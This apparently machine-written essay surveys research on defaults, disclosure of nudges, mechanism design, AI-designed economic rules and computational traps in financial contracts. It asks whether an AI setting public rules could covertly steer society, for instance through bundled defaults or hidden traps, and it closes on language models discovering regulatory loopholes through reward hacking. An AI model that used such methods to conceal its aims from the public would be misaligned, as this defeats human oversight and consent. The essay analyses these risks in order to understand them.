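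Many people also keep the terms a default sets. At one firm studied in *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), automatic enrolment raised the share of staff saving in their fourth month by 72 percentage points. The share saving exactly 2% of their pay, the employer's default rate, rose by 68 points.

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) gives three reasons why defaults work. Keeping the default takes less effort than choosing. People also tend to assume that whoever set the default recommends it. Finally, they measure gains and losses from the default, and because losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, giving something up feels worse than never having had it. People also tend to think first of reasons to keep the default, and those first thoughts have the most influence.

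Knowing about a default should weaken some of its effects more than others. Someone who learns that a landlord profits from a default has a good reason to stop treating it as advice. But knowing about a default doesn't reduce the effort of changing it, and even a tiny effort matters. In *Designing Consent*, a field experiment on website cookie banners, putting options behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards whatever was easier to reach. Steffel and her co-authors compare the effect of a reference point to a visual illusion, which doesn't disappear when someone explains it.

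### Knowing the type and spotting the instance

A *nudge* is a change in *choice architecture*, the way options are arranged and presented, that influences people without removing options or much changing what they cost. Defaults are the best-known kind. Luc Bovens wrote in *The Ethics of Nudge* that such techniques "typically work best in the dark", and he distinguished two ways to disclose them. A government could announce that it uses a certain type of nudge, such as defaults, and leave people to find each instance, or it could make sure that people can recognize each instance when they meet it. In 2011 a committee of Britain's House of Lords preferred to tell people directly about each nudge. It accepted a weaker standard, that a perceptive person could work out what was going on, partly because it feared that fuller disclosure would make nudges less effective.

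Neither standard covers rules chosen to work as a package. Suppose an AI sets three defaults. Leases last one year unless landlord and tenant choose otherwise, employers offer a rail pass unless the worker asks for a parking space, and inherited houses go to auction unless the heirs object. People know that the AI uses defaults and can see each one marked on its form. A careful reader could spot all three and still not know that the AI chose them together to make it easier to leave villages for cities. Each form could be accurate and complete, because the purpose concerns the three defaults together.

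In *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the experiments on disclosure, Michaelsen (2024) proposes that people need to know both that a nudge is present and what it is meant to make them do. A note reading "this default makes you more likely to take the rail pass" would meet that test for the rail pass, but it would tell people nothing about the cities.

### Experiments that warned people

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a practice advance directive, a document stating what medical care they would want if they were too ill to say. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. (The paper gives both 758 and 1,027 as the number of participants.) Some received a form with the comfort options already ticked, and others received one that favoured prolonging life. Half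 learned about the defaults before filling in the form and half afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| | Comfort ticked at first | Prolonging life ticked at first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
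| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Blank second form, after learning of the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning therefore seems to have removed about two-fifths of the effect. The rest remained even though people knew that others had received the opposite default, which should have stopped them from taking theirs as advice. The result on the blank form is more surprising, because people could not have kept the default there just to avoid ticking boxes. Some may have wanted to be consistent, or not wanted to think the matter through again.

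The defaults had no effect on a broader question about the goal of care, where over three-quarters of people chose comfort whichever form they had. They may already have had firm views. But in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) used real directives with 132 seriously ill patients, and the default had a large effect on the general goal too, so defaults can influence even choices that matter enormously to people.

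Steffel and colleagues also told people why the default had been chosen. At a university, they offered 210 people free hot chocolate, with or without whipped cream by default. Sometimes a sign explained that people tend to stick to the default, and that the servers had chosen this one to encourage a healthier or a more indulgent drink. Without the sign, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. With the sign, the figures were 90% and 2%.

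In another of their experiments, 817 people imagined renting a flat with up to fourteen energy-saving features, each of which added a little to the rent. Some read that the landlord wanted to help the environment, and others that he wanted a tax break to "put some money back in my pockets". On average, people took 11.2 features when these were included unless they declined them, and 5.5 when they had to ask for them. The landlord explained how the default worked either before or after they chose, and the timing made no reliable difference. People took about one feature fewer when he wanted the tax break than when he wanted to help the environment, whichever default he used.

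People who were told beforehand also rated the landlord as more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, than people who found out afterwards. An AI that openly explained each of its defaults might therefore gain trust without losing much influence.

People had more to lose in a study by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), who gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would pay towards retiring carbon emission permits. Four of the five groups saw a suggested payment of €8, which they could accept with one click. One of these groups also read that the default might influence them, another that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and another both. The default raised contributions, and none of the three messages significantly changed its effect. The researchers also found no evidence that disclosure backfired by causing *reactance*,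 the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom. With only about 43 students in each group, though, they could easily have missed a modest change.

Most later experiments had similar results. Michaelsen found only one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure reduced the effect. In that study, by Gråd and colleagues, disclosure lowered the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In several experiments by Paunov and colleagues, at least one disclosure message led more people to keep the default. *Transparent by choice* (2022) reports the same for online defaults when the person setting them volunteers the information. A friendly explanation can itself be persuasive, so these experiments may measure the effect of the message as well as the effect of knowing about the default.

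Michaelsen also points out that many participants never took in the disclosure. In two studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed default, and disclosure raised this only to almost 60%. Suppose that knowing about a default halved its effect on a person. The average effect would then be about 83% of its full size without disclosure and 70% with it, a fall of only a sixth, which a small experiment would probably miss. This doesn't explain the result of the landlord experiment, where 90% of people could say which features were the default and 87% could say what the landlord wanted. But there is still stronger evidence that disclosing a default changes little than that knowing about it changes little.

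None of these three teams told participants how society would change if most people kept the default for decades, or that several defaults served one hidden purpose. The landlord mentioned the environment and the students in Rotterdam read about climate protection, but in both cases people learned only how the default would affect their next choice. The experiments show that people mostly keep a default when they know what it is meant to make them choose, but not how they would respond if they learned about the cities.

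One exercise did help people resist the default. When Steffel and colleagues asked them to note down why they might prefer either version of each feature before choosing, the gap between the two defaults fell from 4.4 features to 2.4. Making people wait at least a minute had no effect. Comparing the default with its alternative helped, but people who live under a rule package usually can't do this because they don't know what the rejected packages were.

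### How large the effects are

If nudges barely change behaviour, it matters much less whether people know about them. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about two-thirds of the people who hadn't been nudged. Maier and colleagues replied that year that studies with striking results are more likely to be published, so the average of published studies overstates the effect. Their corrected estimate was 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

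Some nudges can work well even when the average effect is close to zero, and defaults are the most likely to do so. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. An earlier meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, cited by Choi and colleagues, found that defaults have a large effect on average, though it too relied heavily on published work.

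DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem by comparing academic trials with the complete records of two American organisations that run nudges for governments. Nudges in the academic trials raised the share of people doing what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the government trials. According to Choi and colleagues, publication bias accounts for 60–70% of the gap. These trials excluded changes to defaults, so they show mainly that reminders, redesigned letters and similar nudges have small effects. A rule-setter could still use small effects by combining many that push the same way, as in the earlier example of twenty laws that each move half a percent of the population.

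### What automatic enrolment did in the long run

Automatic enrolment is a simple rule that puts workers in the pension plan unless they opt out. Many American employers have added another default, automatic escalation, which raises each worker's contribution by 1% of pay every year up to a limit. Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced one or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before, and followed both groups for up to five years.

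These policies appear to have raised saving by 2.6% of income when their effect is projected from the first year, using assumptions that seem natural given the early research. When Choi and colleagues included what happened later, the estimate fell to 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Much of the difference came from people making their own choices. Workers who had not been enrolled automatically increased their contributions over time and caught up with many of those who had. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% of workers accepted automatic escalation on the first escalation date and 29% on the third, whereas earlier research had suggested that about 85% would. At firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. At one firm, the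 default seems to have led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

Other losses came when people changed jobs. Many left before earning the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and leavers took out 42% of their balances in cash. Nine firms are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. But data from larger groups of workers also show high rates of cashing out and forfeited contributions.

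These results suggest that the public will struggle to foresee what even a simple rule will do, and is unlikely to foresee the joint effect of twenty such rules. Automatic enrolment is about as easy to understand as a rule can be, and economists had payroll records and an obvious outcome to measure, but they still overestimated its lasting effect for years. NBC San Diego notes that some of those who revised the estimate had pioneered the earlier research. In 2018, Beshears, Choi and colleagues had already found, in *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment*, that automatic enrolment raised workers' retirement balances after eight years by only 4–5% of their first year's pay, or a little over two weeks' wages. American law nevertheless came to require most new workplace plans to use both automatic enrolment and escalation from 2025.

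The same results also count against defaults as a way to steer people. People at firms that introduced only automatic enrolment saved about a fifth more than they otherwise would have, but supporters had expected a far larger effect, and there was no public campaign against it. People had repeated chances to reconsider, and over the years many of them took those chances. A default would not wear off in this way for a decision that people make only once, such as whether to sell an inherited house.

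A rule-setter with better forecasts might have avoided the economists' mistake. Employers and pension administrators already had records of how often workers left and what they withdrew, but researchers had to combine them. The missing facts were therefore not the unspoken, local kind that Hayek thought nobody could collect.

They would also have needed to look at several rules at once. During the years studied, an American employer could close a former worker's account if it held less than $1,000 and send the money as a cheque. Nearly all the money in accounts below that limit left the pension system, compared with about half in accounts just above it. Automatic enrolment created many small accounts, so the cheque rule undid part of its effect. Someone judging each rule alone would probably have seen automatic enrolment as a help to savers and the cheque rule as a minor convenience for employers.

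Choi and colleagues suggest that combining defaults with tighter limits on withdrawals might raise saving more. A rule-setter could therefore change how much a country saves by rewriting the withdrawal rule, without changing the enrolment rule.

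## What designed incentives can do to a group's behaviour

Unlike defaults, most laws change what people gain or lose from each choice, through taxes, fines and subsidies. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to choose such rules. The designer starts with the result they want and looks for rules under which people who follow their own interests will produce it.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with an auction. Suppose a seller wants a vase to go to whoever values it most, but only the buyers know what it is worth to them. If the seller fixes the price beforehand and gives the vase to the highest bidder, buyers will exaggerate. If the winner pays their own bid, buyers will bid less than they think the vase is worth. But if the winner pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by lying. Someone who values the vase at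 £100 could bid £120, but that would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between £100 and £120, and then they would pay more than the vase was worth to them.

### A promise that costs nothing

A rule-setter can sometimes change a group's behaviour without spending anything. Suppose two firms that work together each choose between file formats A and B. Each firm earns 2 if both use A, 1 if both use B, and nothing if they differ. A rule-setter then publicly promises to pay 3 to any firm that uses B while the other uses A. The table shows what a firm earns.

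| The other firm uses | Using A | Using B, no promise | Using B, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Without the promise, both firms using A is an equilibrium, and so is both using B. They would probably settle on A because it pays twice as much. With the promise, B pays more whatever the other firm does, so both firms choose B and earn 1 each instead of 2. Neither qualifies for the promised payment, so the rule-setter pays nothing.

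The example uses a method from *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011). The paper considers an outsider who can't change the game, forbid any choice or fine anyone, and can only make promises of payment that people believe. It proves that the outsider can bring about an outcome for free if and only if that outcome was already an equilibrium. Any other outcome costs the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to switch. For example, getting the first firm to use A and the second to use B would cost 3, because the first could gain 1 by switching and the second could gain 2.

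In the paper's own example, the promises help people. Two computer users can each choose a fast line or a slow one, and a line runs at half speed if they share it. An outsider promises 10 to the first user if both choose the fast line, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The first user then takes the fast line and the second the slow one, so the outsider again pays nothing because neither condition is met. Both users do better than they would by sharing. But the first gets 6 and the second gets 4, and the outsider could have reversed this by swapping the users in the promises.

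Like Eli and Fay, the two firms could understand their situation fully and still end up worse off, because each could gain 1 by breaking an agreement to stay with A. The promise has turned a game in which they only needed to coordinate into a prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best choice leaves both worse off. To keep their agreement, they would need an enforceable contract or a relationship long enough for each to punish the other for breaking it. They could also exploit a promise that was too generous. If the payment were 5, one firm could use B while the other used A, and they could split the money for 2.5 each. The rule-setter therefore does best to promise more than 2 but less than 4.

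Such a promise would pass many public tests because it is one sentence long, treats both firms alike and takes nothing from anyone. An auditor would find that the rule-setter had never paid anything under it and might conclude that it had no effect.

The promise also remains easy to understand in a large group. Suppose a thousand firms each earn 2 if they all use A, 1 if they all use B and nothing otherwise. The rule-setter can promise 3 to any firm that uses B while at least one other uses A. B is still each firm's best choice whatever the others do, and anyone who works through the cases can see that this leads all the firms to use B.

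Adding more promises makes the result much harder to predict. If each firm makes ten yes-or-no choices that affect one another, it can combine them in 1,024 ways, and three firms together have more than a billion possible outcomes. The firms might have no practical way to work out the joint effect of ten promises, even if each is only a sentence long. The rule-setter can also face hard calculations. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula easily gives the cost of a single outcome, but they prove that if the rule-setter would accept any of several outcomes, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given budget is enough, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

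### When the best move is obvious

Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) examines when people can easily see their own best move. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if telling the truth is best whatever other people do. The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but bidders have to reason through several cases to see this. Li calls a strategy *obviously* best if, at any point where someone might depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

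Suppose the seller instead raises the price until only one buyer is left. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as equivalent to the second-price auction, since the winner pays roughly what the runner-up would have paid. But the decision is now much easier for a buyer who values the vase at £100. If she leaves when the price is £60, she gets nothing, and that is also the worst that can happen if she plans to stay in until £100. In Li's laboratory experiments, people made fewer mistakes under obviously strategy-proof rules like these.

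The promise to the two firms fails Li's test, because the worst result of choosing B is 1 and the best result of choosing A is 2. To make B obviously best, the rule-setter would have to give each firm an extra 1 when both use B. That would cost 2 and leave the firms as well off as if both had used A. Requiring rules to pass the test would therefore protect the firms from this kind of steering. The same is true whenever people choose once and at the same time. If everyone's choice is obviously best, nobody ends up with less than they could have got by choosing differently, whatever the others had chosen.

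But the test counts only what each person gains in the game. Suppose a town lets each empty shop to the winner of a rising auction. Bidders can easily see when to stay in and when to drop out, but they can't tell from the auction rules whether the high street will have family shops or chain stores in thirty years. If the town wanted chain stores, it could offer only twenty-year leases, which large companies can more easily afford, and the best way to bid would be just as obvious as before.

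### Taxes designed by a machine

Researchers have begun to use machine learning to search for rules. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a simulated economy in which four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Another program, the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and the planner both use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and repeats more often those that raise its score. An agent's score rises with its after-tax income and falls with the work it does, while the planner's score measures the group's welfare.

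The agents practise under random taxes before the planner starts setting rates, so the planner learns how they respond to changes instead of assuming that their behaviour will stay the same. This answers the Lucas critique within the simulation, but not for real taxpayers.

In a simpler economy, where a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez is optimal, the planner found almost the same tax rates as the formula. In the house-building economy with four agents, the planner beat the formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on another, which multiplies equality by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

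With four agents, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the incomes just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for them to explain the planner's taxes intuitively. An agent could still work out its own tax bill from the published rates, but not how the taxes affected its income. When the rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins rose, the two least skilled agents earned less, even though they earned too little to pay that rate. The most skilled builder was buying less wood and stone, which lowered the price those two agents could charge for them.

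These taxes might work badly on real people. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, an earlier version of the study included human volunteers, with "somewhat equivocal" results. They also doubt that voters would accept the planner's rates, which exceeded 50% at every income level and were highest for people with lower incomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on how the researchers define welfare and on the assumption that people respond only in the ways the simulation allows.

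The planner pursues whatever goal its designers choose. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone might manipulate a larger version to increase inequality, and use the AI's results to conceal this.

### Rules chosen to win votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with 4,776 participants, that tested a rule designed by an AI. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, every player received some coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a referee divided it among the players. In the most unequal groups, one player received ten coins a round and the others received two each.

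The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then trained an AI referee to win as many of the imitation players' votes as possible. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use again. The table also includes a separate test of the AI against 61 people who had trained as referees.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
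|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to the coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| A rule an AI learned from perfectly rational imaginary players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

People usually preferred the AI's rule, though it won only 43.5% of the vote against the third rival in the most unequal groups. The AI's rule also rewarded players mainly for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

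The researchers gave the AI no memory so that they could describe its rule with a simple chart. But the players never saw a description and had to work out the rule from their payouts, so their votes show that they liked playing under it, not that they understood it. Players even rated it as more transparent and predictable than equal shares, even though equal shares is about as simple as a rule can be. Those ratings may have reflected how well they did, since the best predictor of a vote was which referee a player expected to earn them more.

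The players also voted after trying both rules, which people choosing a rule package for a society couldn't do.

### A machine's rule in three sentences

A later experiment comes closest to testing a readable rule designed by a machine. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, collected data from 4,952 people who played a game in groups of four. Each group shares an imaginary field of up to 200 flowers. In each round, a manager divides the flowers among the players, who decide how many to keep as money and how many to put back. The number they put back grows by 40%, but an empty field never recovers.

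If the manager gives everyone equal shares, a player can put nothing back and still get a share of what the others put back. Only 5% of these games reached the fortieth round with all four players still receiving flowers. If the manager shares the flowers in proportion to what each player last put back, anyone who puts back nothing gets nothing from then on. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but none still had all four players.

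The researchers trained an AI manager on imitation players to maximise the total money that players kept. New human players earned about 150% more under the AI than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. The AI cut off players who put nothing back, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back in. Its offers predicted what players would put back better than players' past behaviour predicted its offers, which suggests that it led them more than it followed them.

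This policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule that did something similar. It divides a fraction *w* of the flowers equally, and the rest in proportion to what players last put back, where

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

and *R* is the number of flowers in the field. In three sentences, they told the players that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when there were a lot, and more to those who had put back the most when there were few.

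In a test with 40 groups under each manager, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the AI, and the rule shared the money more equally. In another test, with 80 groups each, players earned slightly more under a retrained AI, but the simple rule again shared the money more equally. Players also rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. Making the AI's policy readable therefore reduced players' earnings little or not at all in these tests.

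The explanations players received may partly account for their preference. Those with the AI manager read only that it aimed to help everyone earn as much as possible, a message the researchers deliberately made less informative. The other players knew the rule they played under but had not been told its aim.

The three sentences also left out the important detail that "a lot" of flowers means an almost full field. The rule divides all the flowers equally when there are 200, but only about a third of them when there are 190 and a tenth when there are 180. At 150, which many players would probably call a lot, it divides only about 0.2% equally.

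The researchers tested 101 exponents on imitation players and chose 22 because it earned those players the most. In the simulations, much of the rule's benefit came from letting the field grow nearly full before sharing more equally, because players who returned earlier received too little to participate properly. Many of the other exponents would have fitted the same three-sentence explanation, so a rule-setter with a different aim could have chosen one of them without changing the wording. Publishing the formula would reveal the exponent but not its effect.

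In a final experiment, the researchers told players under the proportional rule that the field would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of what they received. Any one player could still earn more by keeping more. Over three games, these players' earnings fell, while earnings under the retrained AI rose. We can't tell whether the advice helped, because no group played under the proportional rule without it. But it wasn't enough to stop earnings from falling, perhaps because the players couldn't talk to each other or punish anyone who took too much.

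The imitation players predicted all these results well, even for the simple rule, which they had never encountered in training. But Tacchetti and colleagues caution that such models can predict poorly in unfamiliar conditions and can miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behaviour, as when enough people own telephones that everyone else wants one. The games were also much simpler than a society. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a learned rule can sustain cooperation when people share many small, overlapping pools instead of one.

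### The same traders under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders and their payoffs the same and changed only a market's rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result was three trades, with total gains of 120. The traders were all language models, from four model families released in 2025, and each family played 50 trading periods under each set of rules.

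| How they trade | Trades per period | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes a sealed offer, and a central rule matches them | 2.55 | 88.6% |
| Traders arrive one at a time and accept an offer or post their own | 2.42 | 71.5% |
| Sellers name prices, and buyers choose one or pass | 1.52 | 66.5% |
| Buyers name prices, and sellers choose one or pass | 1.41 | 66.2% |
| Random pairs make one proposal each | 1.91 | 56.4% |

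Total gains were almost the same whether sellers or buyers named the prices, but buyers took 83.7% of them when sellers named the prices and only 14.3% when buyers did. The side naming prices often made its offers too generous. With these traders, a rule-setter could favour buyers by letting sellers name the prices, which sounds like a concession to sellers.

The effect might be the opposite with human traders, because economists who run laboratory markets with people have usually found that naming the prices is an advantage. Chupilkin also warns against treating the figures as stable facts about people, or even about language models, which had no money at stake and no training as traders.

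Which rules worked best also depended on the model. When traders arrived one at a time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet achieved 81.4% of the possible gains, its best result under any of the five rules, while Google's Gemini achieved 35.2%, its worst. An AI that tested its rules on simulated citizens could therefore rank them differently depending on which model played the citizens.

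## Whether an AI could foresee what the public cannot

An AI can use public rules to steer people covertly only if it knows something about the rules' effects that the public doesn't. The public can study the rules for as long as it likes, with its own computers, but a result from computer science suggests that someone could still hide a large effect in an arrangement that everyone can inspect. Whether an AI could predict such effects in a real society is a separate question, and most of the relevant tests cover months rather than decades.

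### Traps in public contracts

A reader's comment on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes a crooked lottery. Sam Slick sells 10,000 tickets and promises a prize to anyone whose four-digit number comes up in the state lottery. Every ticket has the number 5473. Each buyer has the usual one-in-10,000 chance of winning, so nobody will find anything wrong by examining a single ticket. But 9,999 times out of 10,000, Sam pays nothing. The flaw is in the set of tickets, and any two buyers who compared theirs would spot it.

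*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a trap that buyers probably couldn't find even by comparing every contract on the market. The paper concerns the kind of contracts that banks built out of mortgages before the 2007–09 financial crisis. In its simplest model, a bank sorts its mortgages into classes, such as loans to people in one state with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has an even chance of default, and every loan in a bad class defaults. The bank knows which classes are bad, but buyers have only a rough idea of how many are likely to be. The bank then pools loans from different classes into contracts, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. Buyers can see every contract and the classes its loans come from.

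Suppose the bank has 1,000 classes of 100 loans each and groups them into 1,000 contracts of 100 loans each. Every loan that doesn't default pays 1, and a contract pays 35 unless more than 65 of its loans default. If 50 of the classes are bad, the bank has 5,000 bad loans to distribute among the contracts.

| Where the bad loans are | Contracts that fail | Cost to the buyers |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 1 in 1,000 | – |
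| 5 in every contract | 4 in 1,000 | about 100 |
| 40 in each of 125 contracts | 110 in 1,000 | about 3,800 |

If buyers had bought the loans directly, the bad ones would have cost them 2,500, since a good loan pays 0.5 on average. Spreading the bad loans evenly almost removes this cost, which is the usual economic argument for such contracts. Concentrating them raises the cost above 2,500, because 40 bad loans usually stop a contract from paying out on its 60 good ones.

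A bank this greedy would get caught, because any two of its overloaded contracts would share about 36 classes, compared with about 10 for two contracts filled at random, and a buyer with a spreadsheet would notice. But overloading is easier to hide in larger contracts. The number of defaults among *D* good loans typically differs from its average by about half of √*D*, and the bank needs only a few times √*D* bad loans to push a contract over its limit. That means 40 loans in a pool of 100, but only about 400, or 4%, in a pool of 10,000 with an equally cautious limit. If there are enough classes and contracts, the resulting overlaps look like chance.

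A buyer with unlimited computing power could still find the trap by checking, for every possible set of classes, whether some group of contracts holds too many loans from it. Random pooling almost never produces such a large cluster, so finding one would expose the bank, even if the buyer didn't know which loans were bad. But there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 classes from 1,000, so real buyers need a shortcut. Computer scientists call this kind of search the *planted dense subgraph* problem. If we draw a dot for every class and every contract, and a line wherever a contract contains a loan from a class, the trap is a group of dots with unusually many lines between them. Arora and colleagues examine the known shortcuts, including counting the classes that pairs of contracts share, and find a wide range of arrangements in which all of them fail.

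The bank doesn't need more computing power than its buyers, because setting the trap is much easier than finding it. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 is quicker than working out the two factors from 39,888,977. If the product has 1,000 digits, which would fit in a paragraph, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time. A seller could put such a number in a contract and promise to pay if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of its factors. Only the seller would have much idea what the contract was worth, even though everyone could read it.

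### Honest sellers and failed contracts

The possibility of a trap also hurts banks that don't set one. In an illustrative calculation, Arora and colleagues consider a bank that needs cash and values a dollar's worth of loans at 90 cents. The table gives the bank's loss as a share of what its loans would be worth if none were bad.

| What the bank sells | Its loss |
|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 6.23% |
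| One contract pooling all of them | about 1% |
| Many contracts, to buyers who can check for traps | 2.34% |
| Many contracts, to buyers who can't check | 8.54% |
| Nothing | 9% |

Buyers who can't rule out a trap assume that there is one and pay less, so the bank does little better than if it had kept everything. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the research, points out that even a trustworthy seller can't prove that its contracts contain no trap. An AI with nothing to hide could have the same difficulty showing that it hadn't chosen its rules for some undisclosed effect.

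In the simplest model, the losses would expose a dishonest bank, because a class in which all 100 loans default is almost certainly a bad one. Arora and colleagues therefore consider a version in which default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in bad ones. Bad loans still default more often on average, 65% of the time against 50%, so the trap still works, but half of the good classes now look just like bad ones. If honest contracts also fail fairly often, the failed contracts don't reveal the trap either.

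A shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, written for a computing magazine, says that buyers in this position could not prove that the bank had tampered with anything. The full paper proves only that buyers couldn't locate the trap, and the proof relies on a related conjecture. It leaves open whether they could tell that the pooling wasn't random.

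The shorter version also describes a real case. In 2010, American regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with an investor who was betting against mortgages, and that together they had picked particularly bad ones for a product called Abacus. Two banks that bought parts of it lost almost $1 billion within months. The alleged scheme needed no difficult mathematics, because the buyers didn't know how the mortgages had been chosen.

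Arora and colleagues suggest several remedies. A trusted public authority could supply the random numbers that decide which loans go into which contract, so that the bank could not rig the assignment. A contract could make the bank pay a large fine if anyone later finds a trap, although a bank might create one by accident while meeting other constraints. Finally, the payment could depend on the loans in a more complicated way, so that tipping a contract would take far more bad loans and leave a cluster dense enough to find. They only sketch this last idea and leave the construction to a later paper.

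### From contracts to rules

The argument depends on a very large number of parts, and it isn't obvious that legible rules would have enough. A computer can list all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no details in moments, so the number of combinations alone couldn't hide a trap in twenty rules. But a code of law can be much longer and still count as readable. Yudkowsky's proposed limit is a month's reading, which at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day comes to nearly six million words, enough for thousands of short provisions that affect one another.

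The bank also has private knowledge, and an AI might too. It might know, for example, which kinds of family would move for a small tax cut and which would stay whatever the tax. It could then write provisions that each looked harmless but together repeatedly affected the families most likely to move. People without the same knowledge wouldn't see this pattern in the published provisions.

The most important difference is that the bank and its buyers agree on exactly how each contract works. Given the list of defaults, anyone can calculate what a contract pays, but nobody can calculate how a property tax will affect the size of cities. A trap in a society's rules would therefore be harder to find, because people would have to discover how the rules work as well as search through them, but it would also be harder to set. The bank needs so few loans to push its contracts past their limits because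 it knows what those limits are. An AI would have to estimate how people respond and allow a wide margin for error. If the effect had to be larger to be reliable, it would also be easier to notice.

The result also depends on an unproved assumption. The Princeton post describes the buyers' problem as NP-complete, which would mean that no known method solves every case quickly. That alone wouldn't protect the bank, since such a problem can still be easy in ordinary cases. Boaz Barak, one of the four researchers, explains in a comment that they make the stronger assumption that the problem is hard in the kind of case a bank would create. *Complex Financial Products* calls this assumption plausible, but less standard than the usual ones in the field and possibly false.

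Another commenter on the post objected that the researchers hadn't measured how long the search would take for contracts of realistic size, or whether an approximate answer would be good enough for buyers. Barak conceded that they hadn't studied real contracts thoroughly, but replied that when a task is impossible in a simple model, real-world complications will probably make it harder. This seems right about checking, but it doesn't help show that an AI could predict a society well enough to have something worth hiding, which is a question about evidence rather than mathematics.

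### Finding loopholes

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, predicted in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI systems would find loopholes in tax and financial rules, perhaps thousands of them. He thought some would be too complicated for people ever to notice. He argued that tax law resembles software because both are long sets of instructions whose faults often come from how separate parts interact. American tax laws run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000.

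Schneier expected ambiguous language to hold AI systems back for a while, because the systems of the time needed formal rules and clear feedback. He also thought it would be "a long time" before they could simulate how people behave, individually and in groups. Language models have removed much of the language obstacle, because they can work from the ordinary wording of a regulation.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how well they do this in 72 simulated regulatory settings. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before certain loopholes were closed. In another 20, the researchers planted loopholes of familiar types, and the last 20 move those to invented worlds. A language model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to maximize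 the score. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what actions each plan involved and what score they would earn. The researchers used these scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning. After each round, their system added a rule to close any loophole the model had used successfully.

In the historical settings, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. Training on the results accounted for only part of this success, since the same model rediscovered 53.75% without further training when it wrote a large number of plans. Four smaller models trained the same way found between 46.25% and 51.88%.

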